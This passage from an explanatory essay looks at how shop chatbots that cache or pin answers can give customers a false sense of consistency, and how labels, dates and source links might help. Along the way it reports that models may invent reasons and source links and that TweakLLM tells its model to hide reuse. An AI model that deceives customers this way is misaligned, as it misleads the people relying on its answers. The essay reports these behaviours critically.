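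Customers may not learn to distrust a wrong stored answer through repeated use either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment with psychology students. When nobody told the students the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier round was about as persuasive as one that had always been right. In another group that did get feedback, reliance on the two assistants diverged. A shop's customers often get no feedback until they act on an answer, for example by trying to return a pair of shoes.

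### Is a stored answer like a professional's opinion?

Prabhune and colleagues point out that we would doubt a professional who answered the same question differently on different days, and they want the same reliability from language models. But a professional's answer stays the same because the reasons for it still hold. A cached answer stays the same because the software copies it. The difference shows when the customer says something more. Suppose a customer has just read that worn shoes can go back within 30 days:

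| What happens next | The returns manager | A cached draw | A pinned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks again next week | Gives the same answer | Returns the same text until it expires | Returns the same text until its owner changes it |
| "Why only 30 days?" | Explains the policy | Sends the question to the model, which may invent a reason | Can include an approved reason |
| "The sole came off the first time I wore them" | Applies the rules for faulty goods | May repeat the general rule | Depends on whether the exclusions cover this wording |
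| "Your website says 60 days" | Checks, and corrects the answer if necessary | Stays the same | Stays the same until somebody tells the owner |

A cache can make a chatbot look completely consistent even when the underlying model is not. It can also store the model's explanations, but Kim and colleagues note that an explanation argues for an answer without necessarily describing how the model reached it. In their experiment, explanations also made wrong answers more persuasive. Without links to sources, agreement with wrong answers was 78.2% when Theta gave no explanation and 82.8% when it did. Storing a plausible explanation with a wrong answer could therefore lead more people to agree with it.

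The software has more difficulty imitating how a good professional adapts to each case, because it can only account for differences that somebody anticipated or that the matching happens to catch. A good professional also reconsiders as soon as a customer points out a mistake, whereas a cached answer keeps going out to other customers until a person or a process outside the cache changes it.

A pinned answer is more like an organisation's published position than one person's opinion, because somebody has approved it and can explain or change it, even though the software can't. The wording should reflect this. "Our policy allows returns within 30 days" presents a shared answer accurately. But if a chatbot generates "I think the brown boots look smarter" once and then sends it to thousands of customers, it presents a chance result as a considered judgement.

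### What a label could tell the customer

An operator could reduce the false impression by labelling stored answers as stored and showing when somebody last checked each one, who approved it and how closely the model's sampled answers agreed.

Some chatbots have offered parts of this. Swoopes and colleagues mention that Google's Bard could show three responses to one prompt, which let users see some of the variation. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report in *When Should I Trust This?* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly link to sources, although the links sometimes misrepresent the source or lead to one that doesn't exist. By contrast, TweakLLM, which adapts stored answers to new questions, instructs its model to leave no sign of reuse.

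Warren and colleagues ran the closest large test of labels, though their labels described confidence and sources, not storage. They showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with one of several labels or none. The labels slightly changed how people judged the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. A label can therefore affect whether somebody checks an answer, but it probably won't protect the shop's reputation if the answer is wrong.

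In interviews with eight people, the same researchers found that users interpreted "confidence" differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. The phrase "stored answer" could cause a similar misunderstanding, because customers might assume that someone had checked the answer before storing it.

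The date needs equal care, because "Updated on 1 October" could mean that a person checked the answer against the policy or that the software renewed the text overnight. The date helps the customer judge whether the answer is still right only if it refers to a person's check.

Agreement between draws is the riskiest item to display because readers can easily mistake "24 of 25 draws gave this answer" for a 96% chance that the answer is right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often without helping them find its errors. Another display, which showed uncertainty for relations within the answer, led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. Neither display counted draws, but both results suggest that people can rely on a precise-looking figure instead of checking the answer.

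The shop could use the count internally and tell customers only about serious disagreement, which is safer than advertising agreement. People in Warren and colleagues' interviews could mostly accept a low-confidence label on an answer that proved right, but a high-confidence label on a wrong answer destroyed their trust.

A link to the written policy is more useful than any of these figures, provided people open it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, although people who click may already be more careful. Quoting the relevant sentence of the policy in the reply would help customers who don't follow links.

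The label on an approved answer could read: "This is the shop's standard answer. The returns manager checked it against our returns policy on 1 October." The label on an ordinary cached answer would have to read: "A language model wrote this answer on 3 October. We give it to everyone who asks this question, and nobody has checked it."
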